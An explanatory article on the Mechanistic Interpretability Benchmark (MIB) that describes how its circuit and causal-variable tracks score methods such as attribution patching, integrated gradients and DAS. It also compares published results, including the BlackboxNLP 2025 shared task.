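# The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) and shared standards for evaluating interpretability methods

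## Why interpretability methods were hard to compare, and what MIB holds constant

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) is a public test of methods meant to find where in a language model a particular computation happens. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their causal roles. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the benchmark in their paper *MIB* at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

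The benchmark has two tracks. The circuit track compares methods for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task, and the connections between those parts. The causal variable track compares methods for finding where the model holds a particular quantity, such as the carried digit in an addition. Both tracks fix the tasks, models, inputs and scoring, so a difference in score is more likely to come from a difference between methods.

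### Looking inside a model

The language models in question are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a hidden vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors using attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which are small, simple neural networks that process the vector at a single position. Both read from a running total at each position, called the residual stream, and add their output back to it. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) note in *CausalGym* that any information in the prompt that affects the answer must therefore be present in the residual stream at some token in every layer, so researchers can look for it in any layer. At the end, the model turns the last vector into one logit per token in its vocabulary, a raw score for how likely that token is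 to come next.

Each of these parts is a component, and so is a single number inside a hidden vector. A circuit is a subset of the components and the connections (edges) between them that researchers propose to explain how the model does a task.

The usual way to test such a proposal is activation patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate the inputs with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which a good model completes with "Mary". This is indirect object identification, or IOI, the most studied task in the field. Its partner, the counterfactual input, is the same sentence with three unrelated names: Gary and Nora go to the store, and Naomi buys the flowers. The experiment then runs like this:

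1. Run the model on the original sentence and note how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John".
2. Run it on the counterfactual sentence and store the value of every component.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one component with its stored value.
4. Compare the gap between "Mary" and "John" with the gap from the first run. If it has shrunk, that component was carrying something about the names that the answer relied on.

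Ablation means overwriting a component to remove its normal contribution. Researchers can patch in a value from a counterfactual, or use zeros or an average over many prompts. To test a whole circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the gap remains.

### Why a better score might not mean a better method

Mueller and colleagues start from the problem that new interpretability methods appear quickly and it is hard to tell which of them improve on the old ones. The paper that proposes a method tends to pick its own tasks and metric. Arora and colleagues had made the same complaint a year earlier, writing that new methods had only been tested on "one-off datasets". If every method does best on the tasks and metric its own paper chose, a reported gain may reflect those choices rather than progress.

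A circuit's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. Miller and colleagues compared the patching set-ups in seven earlier works on six choices, including whether to ablate components or edges, what to overwrite them with, and at which tokens. No two of the seven agreed on all six. They then tested the best-known circuit in the field, the one found earlier for IOI in the small model GPT-2, under different set-ups without changing the circuit. The original test had found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. When they ablated edges instead of components, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100%, which would mean that the circuit's preference for the right name is stronger than the whole model's. Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave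 substantially higher figures than averaging first.

None of this proves that the IOI circuit is wrong, but readers can learn very little from comparing 87% in one paper with 95% in another unless the set-ups match. Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known code, so the true algorithm is known. In one of them, an edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Overwriting the edge with zeros destroys that information and breaks the model, while patching it from another input changes nothing. Whether the edge belongs in the "correct" circuit therefore depends on the ablation. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that patched from other inputs, but scored them against the circuit implied by zero ablation, and the methods appeared to fail. When scored against the matching circuit, with all three working at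 the level of edges, they recovered it perfectly.

The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking, so two papers could accurately report opposite results. Arora and colleagues compared ways of finding a direction in a hidden vector that controls the model's output. On their largest model, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction under supervision, scored 9.95, while a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the vector, scored 3.42. But DAS is powerful enough to make a model produce arbitrary outputs, so they also scored each method after correcting for that ability. After the correction, the probe led 3.79 to 2.48, and it led on every model with 160 million parameters or more.

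Mueller and colleagues propose a stable common standard as the remedy. They acknowledge that choosing a benchmark means making a claim about what matters to a field, and theirs centres on localization. One reason is that, by their account, most methods in mechanistic interpretability either locate something or featurize, which means transforming a hidden vector so that a quantity is easier to isolate, and many do both. Another is that localization comes first in the field's main aim, which the plain-language summary of *MIB* describes as finding the parts that handle a task and then working out what they do. The circuit track scores only the first step. Localization is also practical to test, because a computer can score the result of overwriting a component. The benchmark does little to test whether a method helps put the mechanism into words, which some readers may consider the hard part.

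### What earlier benchmarks left open

MIB was not the first attempt at a shared test, and several of its predecessors cover ground that it does not.

*FIND* (2023) tests how well an automated interpreter can describe a function whose structure the researchers already know. The interpreter treats the function as a black box and learns about it by trying inputs, so the test does not measure whether a method can find the function inside a network.

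*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can separate the attributes of one entity. For example, a good method should change the continent that a model assigns to Paris without changing the language it assigns to the city. The data span cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, but the experiments used only one model, Llama2-7B, and the benchmark does not cover circuits. CausalGym tests a wider range of models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 29 grammatical tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. It limits every method to one direction in the vector, which suits a two-way contrast like singular and plural but would be too restrictive for most other quantities.

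In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed the lack of known correct circuits by training 86 small transformers to contain circuits specified beforehand, with a penalty whenever a part outside the circuit affected the output. A proposed circuit could then be checked against the correct one. They found that a method that tests edges one at a time clearly beat one that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004), which settled a comparison on which earlier evidence had been unclear. However, each model does only one task, and even the IOI model has only six layers with four attention heads each, so success on these models may not carry over to a model that learned from ordinary text.

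Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that learn, without task labels, to rewrite hidden vectors as a few active features out of many. They have their own benchmark, *SAEBench*, in which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics and found that gains on the usual measures did not reliably bring gains in practical use. SAEBench is designed to rank SAEs against one another, so someone choosing between an SAE and DAS would need a different test.

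It also has flaws. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its evaluations and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At one setting, both gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, as if training made it worse. When Chanin compared four close variants of one design, only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven measured how well the SAE reconstructs its input. If MIB or any other benchmark in the area becomes a standard, any faults it has will affect everyone who uses it.

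### The tasks and models

MIB combines parts of this earlier work. Huang and Geiger worked on RAVEL, Gupta and Arcuschin worked on InterpBench, and all four co-wrote MIB. MIB's two tracks share four core tasks, and the causal variable track adds RAVEL.

| Task | What the model must do | Illustrative prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person on the receiving end | When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for | Mary |
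| Arithmetic | Add or subtract two small numbers | What is the sum of 27 and 35? | 62 |
| Synthetic multiple choice (MCQA) | Find a fact stated in the prompt and give its letter | A leaf is green. What colour is a leaf? A. red B. green C. white D. black | B |
| ARC | Answer a school science question by letter | Which material conducts electricity best? A. glass B. rubber C. copper D. wood | C |
| RAVEL (variable track only) | Recall an attribute of an entity | Paris is in the continent of | Europe |

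Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and MCQA and ARC because they had not. The familiar tasks help check the benchmark, since a scoring scheme that contradicted well-established findings about IOI would be suspect. But researchers also developed the methods on familiar tasks, which could explain some of a method's success. MCQA and ARC reduce that risk. They are also useful to compare because they share an answer format, but the MCQA prompt contains the answer while ARC requires the model to know some science.

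Four of the five models are ordinary language models with public weights, which patching requires: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They range from a little over 0.1 billion parameters to about 8 billion. Their range of ability matters as much as their range of size, because a method cannot locate the mechanism of a skill that a model lacks. GPT-2 Small, for example, can do IOI but is of little use for school science. The fifth model comes from the InterpBench line and contains a known IOI circuit, so in this one case, results on the circuit track can be checked against the correct circuit.

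### Why the counterfactuals come with the data

Comparing methods requires using the same counterfactual inputs as well as the same tasks and models, because the counterfactual inputs determine what a patching experiment measures. An example prompt is "When Nick and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the answer is Nick.

If the counterfactual has three unrelated names, as in the flowers example, nearly everything about the names differs between the two prompts. Patching then picks up any component that handles names, from heads that detect that John occurs twice to heads that carry Nick's name to the end of the sentence. If the counterfactual instead keeps the opening and changes only the giver, it ends "Nick gave a book to" and the answer becomes John. A component that only records which two people are in the story has much the same value in both prompts, so patching it has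 almost no effect. Patching then picks up the components that distinguish the giver from the receiver.

The counterfactual could also swap the order of the opening names: "When John and Nick went to the shop, John gave a book to". The answer is still Nick, but the repeated name now comes first. If a component passes later layers the position of the name to avoid, patching it from this prompt will push the model towards John, but if it passes the name itself, patching it will leave the answer unchanged. All of these experiments are sensible, but they can identify different components, so methods that use different experiments are not directly comparable.

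MIB therefore supplies counterfactuals with the prompts. Researchers can search however they like, including with other kinds of ablation, but MIB scores all results using the same replacement values.

### Data splits and leaderboards

MIB divides its data into four parts. Methods that learn from examples use the training set, and researchers tune their settings on the validation set and can check their results on a public test set. The organisers keep a private test set for the leaderboard, so that nobody can adjust a method to the exact prompts that decide its rank. This does much less to prevent researchers from fitting methods to the tasks, which everyone knows in advance.

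Dataset sizes vary a good deal by task. In mib-bench's *arithmetic_addition*, the public addition data on the hosting site Hugging Face, the maintainers cut the test set to 1,000 randomly selected examples. That file is about a fortieth of the whole dataset, which suggests about 40,000 addition prompts in all, and a template can generate more as needed. ARC can't grow this way because it is a fixed collection of 7,787 questions. RAVEL's city prompts combine 3,552 cities with 150 templates.

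MIB has a separate leaderboard for each of its two tracks, because one takes circuits and the other takes the locations of variables, and no common scale would rank them together. The change log of mib-bench's *leaderboard* lists two fixes made some months after the benchmark first appeared, one for ARC submissions and one for inconsistent variable names in IOI and RAVEL. Anyone comparing an early entry with a late one should probably check which version of the code scored each.

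## How MIB scores methods that find circuits, and which do best

The circuit track builds on faithfulness, the share of the full model's preference for the right answer that survives when only the circuit works normally. Let m be how far the logit for the original prompt's answer exceeds the logit for the counterfactual prompt's answer. MIB measures m in the full model N, in the circuit C (after ablating everything outside it) and in the empty circuit ∅ (after ablating everything). Faithfulness is then:

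f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

If m is 4 in the full model, −2 in the empty circuit and 2.5 in the circuit, faithfulness is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because models often contain parts that push towards the wrong answer, and a circuit may leave them out.

### Two scores from one measure

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers were using faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the parts that help the model do the task. Others want to explain the model's whole algorithm, so they want every part with a strong effect, including parts that get in the way. A circuit that outperforms the model is a success for one group and a mismatch for the other. MIB therefore has two metrics:

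- Integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk
- Integrated circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here k is the share of the model's edges in the circuit. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve; higher is better, and there is no upper limit. CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is best. Because both metrics cover every circuit size, researchers can't improve a method's score by choosing a favorable size. In practice, MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and joins the points with straight lines.

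MIB usually computes its two metrics, CPR and CMD, on different circuits. Most methods give each edge a positive or negative score. MIB builds circuits from the edges with the highest scores for CPR, but from those with the largest absolute scores for CMD. A method can therefore do well on one metric and poorly on the other. When Mueller and colleagues ran plain attribution patching on Qwen-2.5 for IOI, it got a CMD of 0.15, far better than the 0.72 of random circuits, but a CPR of 0.26, slightly worse than random.

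Some methods select edges and others select whole nodes (attention heads or MLP blocks) or single neurons, which in MIB means any one dimension of any hidden vector. To compare their sizes, MIB uses a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ (neurons of u in the circuit / all neurons of u), summed over the edges (u, v) in C

When a circuit includes a node, MIB counts all of the node's outgoing edges. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the circuit contains a quarter of its neurons, the head adds 50 edges to the count. MIB then divides the total by the number of edges in the model.

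### How little the small circuits count

The figures in the next three paragraphs are an independent calculation from the ten sizes, not one that Mueller and colleagues report.

Suppose circuits made of random edges have a faithfulness of 0 at every size up to 50%. The whole model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so the line from 50% to 100% has a triangle of area ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 under it. CPR is then 0.25 and CMD is the remaining 0.75. MIB's random circuits on GPT-2 get exactly these scores, so a useless method still gets a CPR of about 0.25. If a curve never rises above 1, its CPR and CMD add up to about 1.

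Circuits with less than 10% of the edges cover a tenth of the horizontal axis, so they contribute only about a tenth of the integral. The 50% circuit alone gets 40% of the weight. A method that recovers nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% would have a CMD of 0.014. One that recovers everything with 0.1% would score 0, so a twentyfold difference in circuit size changes the score by about 0.01. A method that recovers nothing until it has 10% of the edges would still get 0.07, which is better than several of the best published results on MIB's harder tasks.

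This is awkward for a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues present as favouring concise circuits. It separates methods that need half the model from methods that need a tenth of it, but circuits that a person could read are much smaller, and performance at those sizes barely affects the scores. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) also complain in *Slaying the Hydra* that the step from 1% to 2% counts no more than the step from 50% to 51%. The weighting affects CPR too. The 20% and 50% circuits together carry 60% of the weight, so a CPR of 3 probably means that large circuits far overshoot the model.

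### The methods and what they cost

Exact patching is the most direct method and requires the most computation. It repeats the activation patching experiment for each edge and records the change in m. The number of runs grows with the number of edges, so the method is impractical for large models.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the model's gradients. For an edge from u to v, the estimate is:

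effect ≈ (aᵤ − a′ᵤ) × ∂m/∂aᵥ

The bracket is the difference between u's output on the original prompt and on the counterfactual, and the derivative is how sensitive m is to v's input. The amount of computation no longer depends on the number of edges. However, the method can miss important edges because it takes the slope at a single point. For example, if a value is 10 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and it raises m only until it reaches 5, the slope at 10 is zero. Attribution patching then gives the edge no importance, even though patching it would lower m.

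Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope over several points between the two values:

effect ≈ (a − a′) × (1/Z) Σ ∂m/∂a, with the slopes taken at a′ + (z/Z)(a − a′)

In the example, half of the points have a positive slope, so the average is about right. Mueller and colleagues use Z = 5 steps and test two variants. EAP-IG-inputs moves only the input embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) from one prompt to the other and lets the model compute everything else, so it needs about Z runs. EAP-IG-activations moves the values inside each layer separately, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers.

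Information flow routes (IFR) use neither counterfactuals nor interventions. An edge from u to v gets a high score if u's output closely resembles v's input, on the theory that u then contributed much of that input. Because the score measures only similarity, it doesn't show what would happen if the edge were changed.

Learned-mask methods find circuits by training a mask over the model's edges. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), the one in MIB's comparison, learns a probability of keeping each edge. The training objective favours masks that drop as many edges as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. UGS evaluates many edges together but needs a lot of memory.

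### Which methods did best

The table shows some of Mueller and colleagues' results on the public test set. Each cell gives CMD (lower is better) and then CPR (higher is better), except in the known-circuit column.

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.74 / 0.26 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | not run |
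| Attribution patching (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.11 / 0.80 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.11 / 1.04 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
| Node-level integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.76 | 0.20 / 0.29 | 0.67 / 0.26 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.36 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | not run |

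Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs does best on average. The results support this on both metrics, but much more clearly on CPR. EAP-IG-inputs has a mean CPR of 1.56 across the eleven combinations of task and model, against 0.93 for plain attribution patching. Its mean CMD is 0.07, against 0.08, so the extra steps help very little if the only goal is to find circuits that behave like the model.

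The known-circuit column gives each method's AUROC on the small model with a built-in IOI circuit. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a random edge from that circuit above a random edge outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing should give about 0.5. EAP-IG-activations leads with 0.81. EAP-IG-inputs, which does best overall on faithfulness, only ties with IFR, which does badly on most of the real models. That could mean that a method can do well on faithfulness without being as good at finding the right edges, or just that one tiny model is a poor guide. Assigning edges random scores gave an average AUROC of 0.44 over three seeds, so gaps of a few hundredths shouldn't count for much.

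Exact patching measures the true effect of every edge, yet it does poorly on Qwen-2.5. Its AUROC of 0.28 means that reversing its ranking would have worked better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow. They also suggest that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many, which is a deeper problem that attribution methods share.

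Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example of this from GPT-2. A group of heads called name movers copies the right name to the output, and a group of backups takes over if the name movers fail. Patching the name movers alone had an effect of 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups, because the backups compensated. When the researchers also held later components at their original values in some of the runs, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. But this compensation can't fully explain MIB's results, since exact patching does best on GPT-2, and UGS, which considers edges together, is not the best method overall.

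Node-level circuits do poorly on CMD because each node brings all its outgoing edges, whether or not they matter, and so uses up the size limit quickly. A single whole node could exceed the limit for the smallest circuits, so Mueller and colleagues select individual neurons when they run these methods, but the CMD scores with integrated gradients still range from 0.18 to 0.67. Node-level circuits do better on CPR. On multiple choice with Llama-3.1, the node-level version scores 1.87, well above the 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs.

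A method's performance also depends on what it overwrites edges with during the search. Attribution patching usually did better with counterfactual values than with averages or learned values called optimal ablations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because MIB uses counterfactual values to score the circuits.

Mueller and colleagues left out methods that took more than a week, so exact patching and optimal ablations have scores only for GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 and the known-circuit model. UGS has the same gaps because it would not fit on an 80-gigabyte graphics card. The claim that approximations match or beat methods that need more compute is therefore based on results from small models. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 also have no arithmetic scores for any method, because they split numbers into separate digits.

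### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025, and three teams entered the circuit track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entries matched or beat the strongest baselines, but this overstates some of the results.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods. Their best entry, a hybrid, averages the edge scores of plain attribution patching, both integrated-gradients variants and a learned mask that starts from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. On the private test set, its CPR averaged 1.83 over three combinations of task and model, against 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs. On CMD the two tied at 0.03, and the hybrid was slightly worse on both IOI models. The CMD comparison is uncertain, however, because the figures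 that Mondorf and colleagues give for EAP-IG-inputs (0.02, 0.01 and 0.05) match those that Mueller and colleagues list for EAP-IG-activations. Against the figures that Mueller and colleagues give for EAP-IG-inputs (0.03, 0.02 and 0.08), the hybrid ties on two combinations and does better on the third. A simpler ensemble without the learned mask had a CPR of only 0.79 on multiple choice, against the baseline's 1.15.

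Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the integrated-gradients scores and changed how they turned them into a circuit. They made three changes:

- They recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the data and dropped edges without a reliable sign. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others.
- For CMD, they reserved a share of each circuit for helpful edges. Choosing by magnitude alone can fill a small circuit with harmful ones, which is also why *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD.
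- They replaced the usual greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

The gains were small. On GPT-2, CMD improved from 0.0308 to 0.0294, and on Gemma-2 it got worse for both IOI and multiple choice. The largest CPR gain was on Qwen-2.5 for IOI, from 2.27 to 2.51. But the 2.27 came from their rerun of the baseline, and Mueller and colleagues had reported 1.63 for it on the same public test. On Gemma-2, the rerun gave 5.62 instead of 3.20. Implementation details evidently changed CPR more than the new method did. In the competition, the entry had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, much worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

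In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. The number of paths is enormous, so they searched backwards from the output and extended only paths whose effect passed a threshold. This worked well on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24 on IOI. On Qwen-2.5 the scores were 0.57 and 0.35, not far from random. They suspect that their search found too few edges in the deeper model. Arad and colleagues' published CMD table mistakenly lists IPE's 0.54 for multiple choice on Qwen-2.5 under Llama-3.1 arithmetic.

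There is a more general problem with the published comparison. Arad and colleagues label all their scores as private-test results, but their baseline figures are the ones that Mueller and colleagues reported for the public test. The new entries were therefore up against scores from different prompts. The effect is small but enough to change some close results on CPR:

| Entry and model (IOI) | Entry's CPR | EAP-IG-inputs, as published (public test) | EAP-IG-inputs, private test |
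|---|---|---|---|
| Edge selection, GPT-2 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Edge selection, Qwen-2.5 | 1.71 | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| Edge selection, Llama-3.1 | 2.39 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble, GPT-2 | 2.43 | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Hybrid ensemble, Qwen-2.5 | 1.88 | 1.63 | 1.73 |

Against the matching baseline, the edge-selection entry ties on GPT-2 and loses on Qwen-2.5, rather than narrowly winning on both. The hybrid still leads, though only narrowly on GPT-2, where exact patching scored 2.39 on the private test. The published CMD comparison also omits exact patching, which had a private-test CMD score of 0.01 on GPT-2, better than any entry's.

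The private baselines also contain a discrepancy. For multiple choice on Qwen-2.5, Mueller and colleagues list a CPR of 1.61 for EAP-IG-inputs, while Mondorf and colleagues list 1.15. The lower figure is more plausible because the public score was 1.16, but if 1.61 is right, the hybrid lost there as well.

### Newer methods in 2026

RelP, a method that Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tries to get good estimates from a single backward pass, the step that computes gradients. It treats the model's nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers when computing the gradient, which avoids the averaging that integrated gradients need. These are its CMD scores on Llama-3.1, next to the older figures:

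| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching (EAP) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

On these numbers, RelP ties with plain attribution patching, which takes just as little compute, although the paper calls RelP the best attribution method on MIB. RelP wins outright only on ARC Challenge. Its row is also the best of several variants and has no CPR scores.

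Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, scored components without using gradients or patching. They ran the right and wrong answers through the model as isolated tokens, took the difference between the resulting vectors, and gave a component a high score if its output moved in that direction when the prompt changed. The method's CMD on IOI was 0.06 for GPT-2 and 0.04 for Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.03 and 0.01 in their own reruns of EAP-IG-inputs. That is a respectable result for such a simple method, and they were not trying to beat the baselines. But their CPR figures aren't comparable with MIB's. They give EAP-IG-inputs 0.97 on GPT-2, where Mueller and colleagues found 1.85, and in most cells CPR and CMD add up to 1. One likely explanation is that they computed both metrics on the same circuits.

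MAttr, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), seems to have the highest CPR scores so far. It scores about 4 to 8 on eight tasks from an extended set called MIB+, where random circuits get about 0.26. A score of 8 means that, averaged across sizes, the circuits prefer the right answer eight times as strongly as the model does. CPR rewards this, but such circuits are far from reproducing the model's behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's released circuits with their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of components matter when patched together. On MIB's public test, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat MAttr on CMD.

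## How MIB scores methods that find causal variables, and which do best

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what any of them represents. For the causal variable track, researchers write a causal model, which is a small algorithm that could solve the task. They then look for where the language model represents one of the algorithm's variables.

For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use a causal model based on the method children learn at school. It splits both numbers into tens and ones, sets a carry variable to 1 if the ones add up to more than 9 and to 0 otherwise, and adds the carry to the tens. This is only a hypothesis about the language model, which may add in some other way.

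### Making the same change in both models

MIB tests the hypothesis with interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it has on a counterfactual input. With 17 + 25 as the original prompt and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual, the test runs like this:

1. Run the causal model on both sums. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47 the carry is 0.
2. Run the causal model on 17 + 25 again with the carry set to 0. The tens are now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the expected output is 32.
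3. Run the language model on 30 + 47 and store the features that supposedly hold the carry.
4. Run the language model on 17 + 25, but overwrite those features with the stored values. If it answers 32, the pair counts as a match.

Neither sum has 32 as its answer, so the language model is unlikely to output 32 unless the swap changed the carry and little else. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs where the language model's output after the swap matches the causal model's. MIB leaves out pairs where the language model gets either unaltered prompt wrong. A high score supports a claim about only the variable tested, since the rest of the language model's method could still differ from the causal model.

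A variable may be spread across several numbers in a hidden vector, so methods can first apply a featurizer, an invertible function that rewrites the vector in other coordinates. Suppose a vector has two numbers, (5, 1) on the original prompt and (2, 2) on the counterfactual, and the variable is their sum. The featurizer rewrites each vector as a sum and a difference, giving (6, 4) and (4, 0). Replacing only the original's sum with the counterfactual's gives (4, 4). Reversing the featurizer turns this into (4, 0), which differs from the original vector in both numbers and goes back into the language model.

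### What each method learns

Mueller and colleagues compared five baselines:

- **Full vector** swaps the whole hidden vector and learns nothing.
- **DBM on neurons** learns a mask over the individual numbers in the vector. Training favours masks that make the language model's output after a swap match the causal model's.
- **DBM on principal components** first rotates the vector to the directions along which it varies most, which requires no labels, and then learns a mask over those directions.
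- **DBM on SAE features** learns a mask over the features of public sparse autoencoders, from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections.
- **DAS** learns the directions themselves. It starts from random perpendicular directions and adjusts them until swapping along them gives the output that the causal model predicts.

The three DBM methods use supervision from the causal model only to choose features, while DAS also uses it to learn the features themselves. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected DAS to do best and treated it as an upper reference point for the others. Researchers set the number of DAS directions in advance, using, for example, 16 for the carry and half the size of the vector for the letter of a multiple-choice answer.

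For these tasks, the researchers tried a few hand-picked token positions and kept the best at each layer. The table shows the mean accuracy, in percent, across layers and types of counterfactual, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Model | DAS | DBM, neurons | DBM, principal components | DBM, SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
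| Multiple choice: position | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Multiple choice: letter | Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Multiple choice: letter | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| RAVEL: continent | Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| RAVEL: continent | Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
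| RAVEL: country | Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| RAVEL: country | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL: language | Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| RAVEL: language | Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Addition: carry | Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
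| Addition: carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

### Where DAS leads and where it does not

MIB reports accuracy for 18 combinations of variable and model, including those with Qwen-2.5 and the ARC science questions. DAS has the highest mean accuracy in 17 of them. The exception is the carry variable in Gemma-2, where DBM on neurons scores 33 and DAS scores 31, both poor.

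DAS has less of an advantage at the best layer. DBM on neurons beats it for the carry in Gemma-2, for the letter in Gemma-2's multiple choice, and for the letter in ARC on both models. Even the full vector scores 99 or 100 for the letter in every case. At the last token of the last layer, the model is about to output the letter, so swapping the whole vector there is certain to transfer it. A high best-layer score for the letter is therefore very weak evidence that a method works well.

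The position of the right answer is a better test. The causal model first finds which option is right and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is second in the original prompt, with options lettered A, B, C and D, and third in the counterfactual, with options lettered E, Z, F and L. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the language model answer C, while swapping in its letter should make it answer F. A method has to separate the two variables to get both right. In Gemma-2, DAS isolated the position first at the token of the correct letter, in the middle layers, and then at the last token, which fits the two steps of the causal model.

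On RAVEL, half of the prompts are about the attribute that the researchers swap, so the answer should change, and the other half are about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. A method that did nothing would therefore score roughly 50. Relative to that baseline, DAS does fairly well on continents, but its mean scores of 57 and 58 on countries are modest. DAS did worse when the counterfactual was an ordinary Wikipedia sentence mentioning a city than when it was a prompt about a specific attribute.

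### The error score for indirect object identification

For IOI, MIB measures how well the causal model predicts a number. Earlier research on GPT-2 had found four attention heads that make the model less likely to repeat the giver's name. They carry two signals, one for the name itself and one for its position in the sentence. Mueller and colleagues fitted this formula for how far the right name's logit exceeds the giver's:

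gap = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal

Each signal is 1 normally and −1 if the researchers swap in the opposite value. The predicted gap is about 2.8 with no swap, 1.3 after swapping the name and −1.2 after swapping the position. The score is the mean squared error between this prediction and the language model's actual gap, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Position | Name |
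|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| DBM, neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DBM, principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Full vector (whole heads) | 2.45 | 2.82 |

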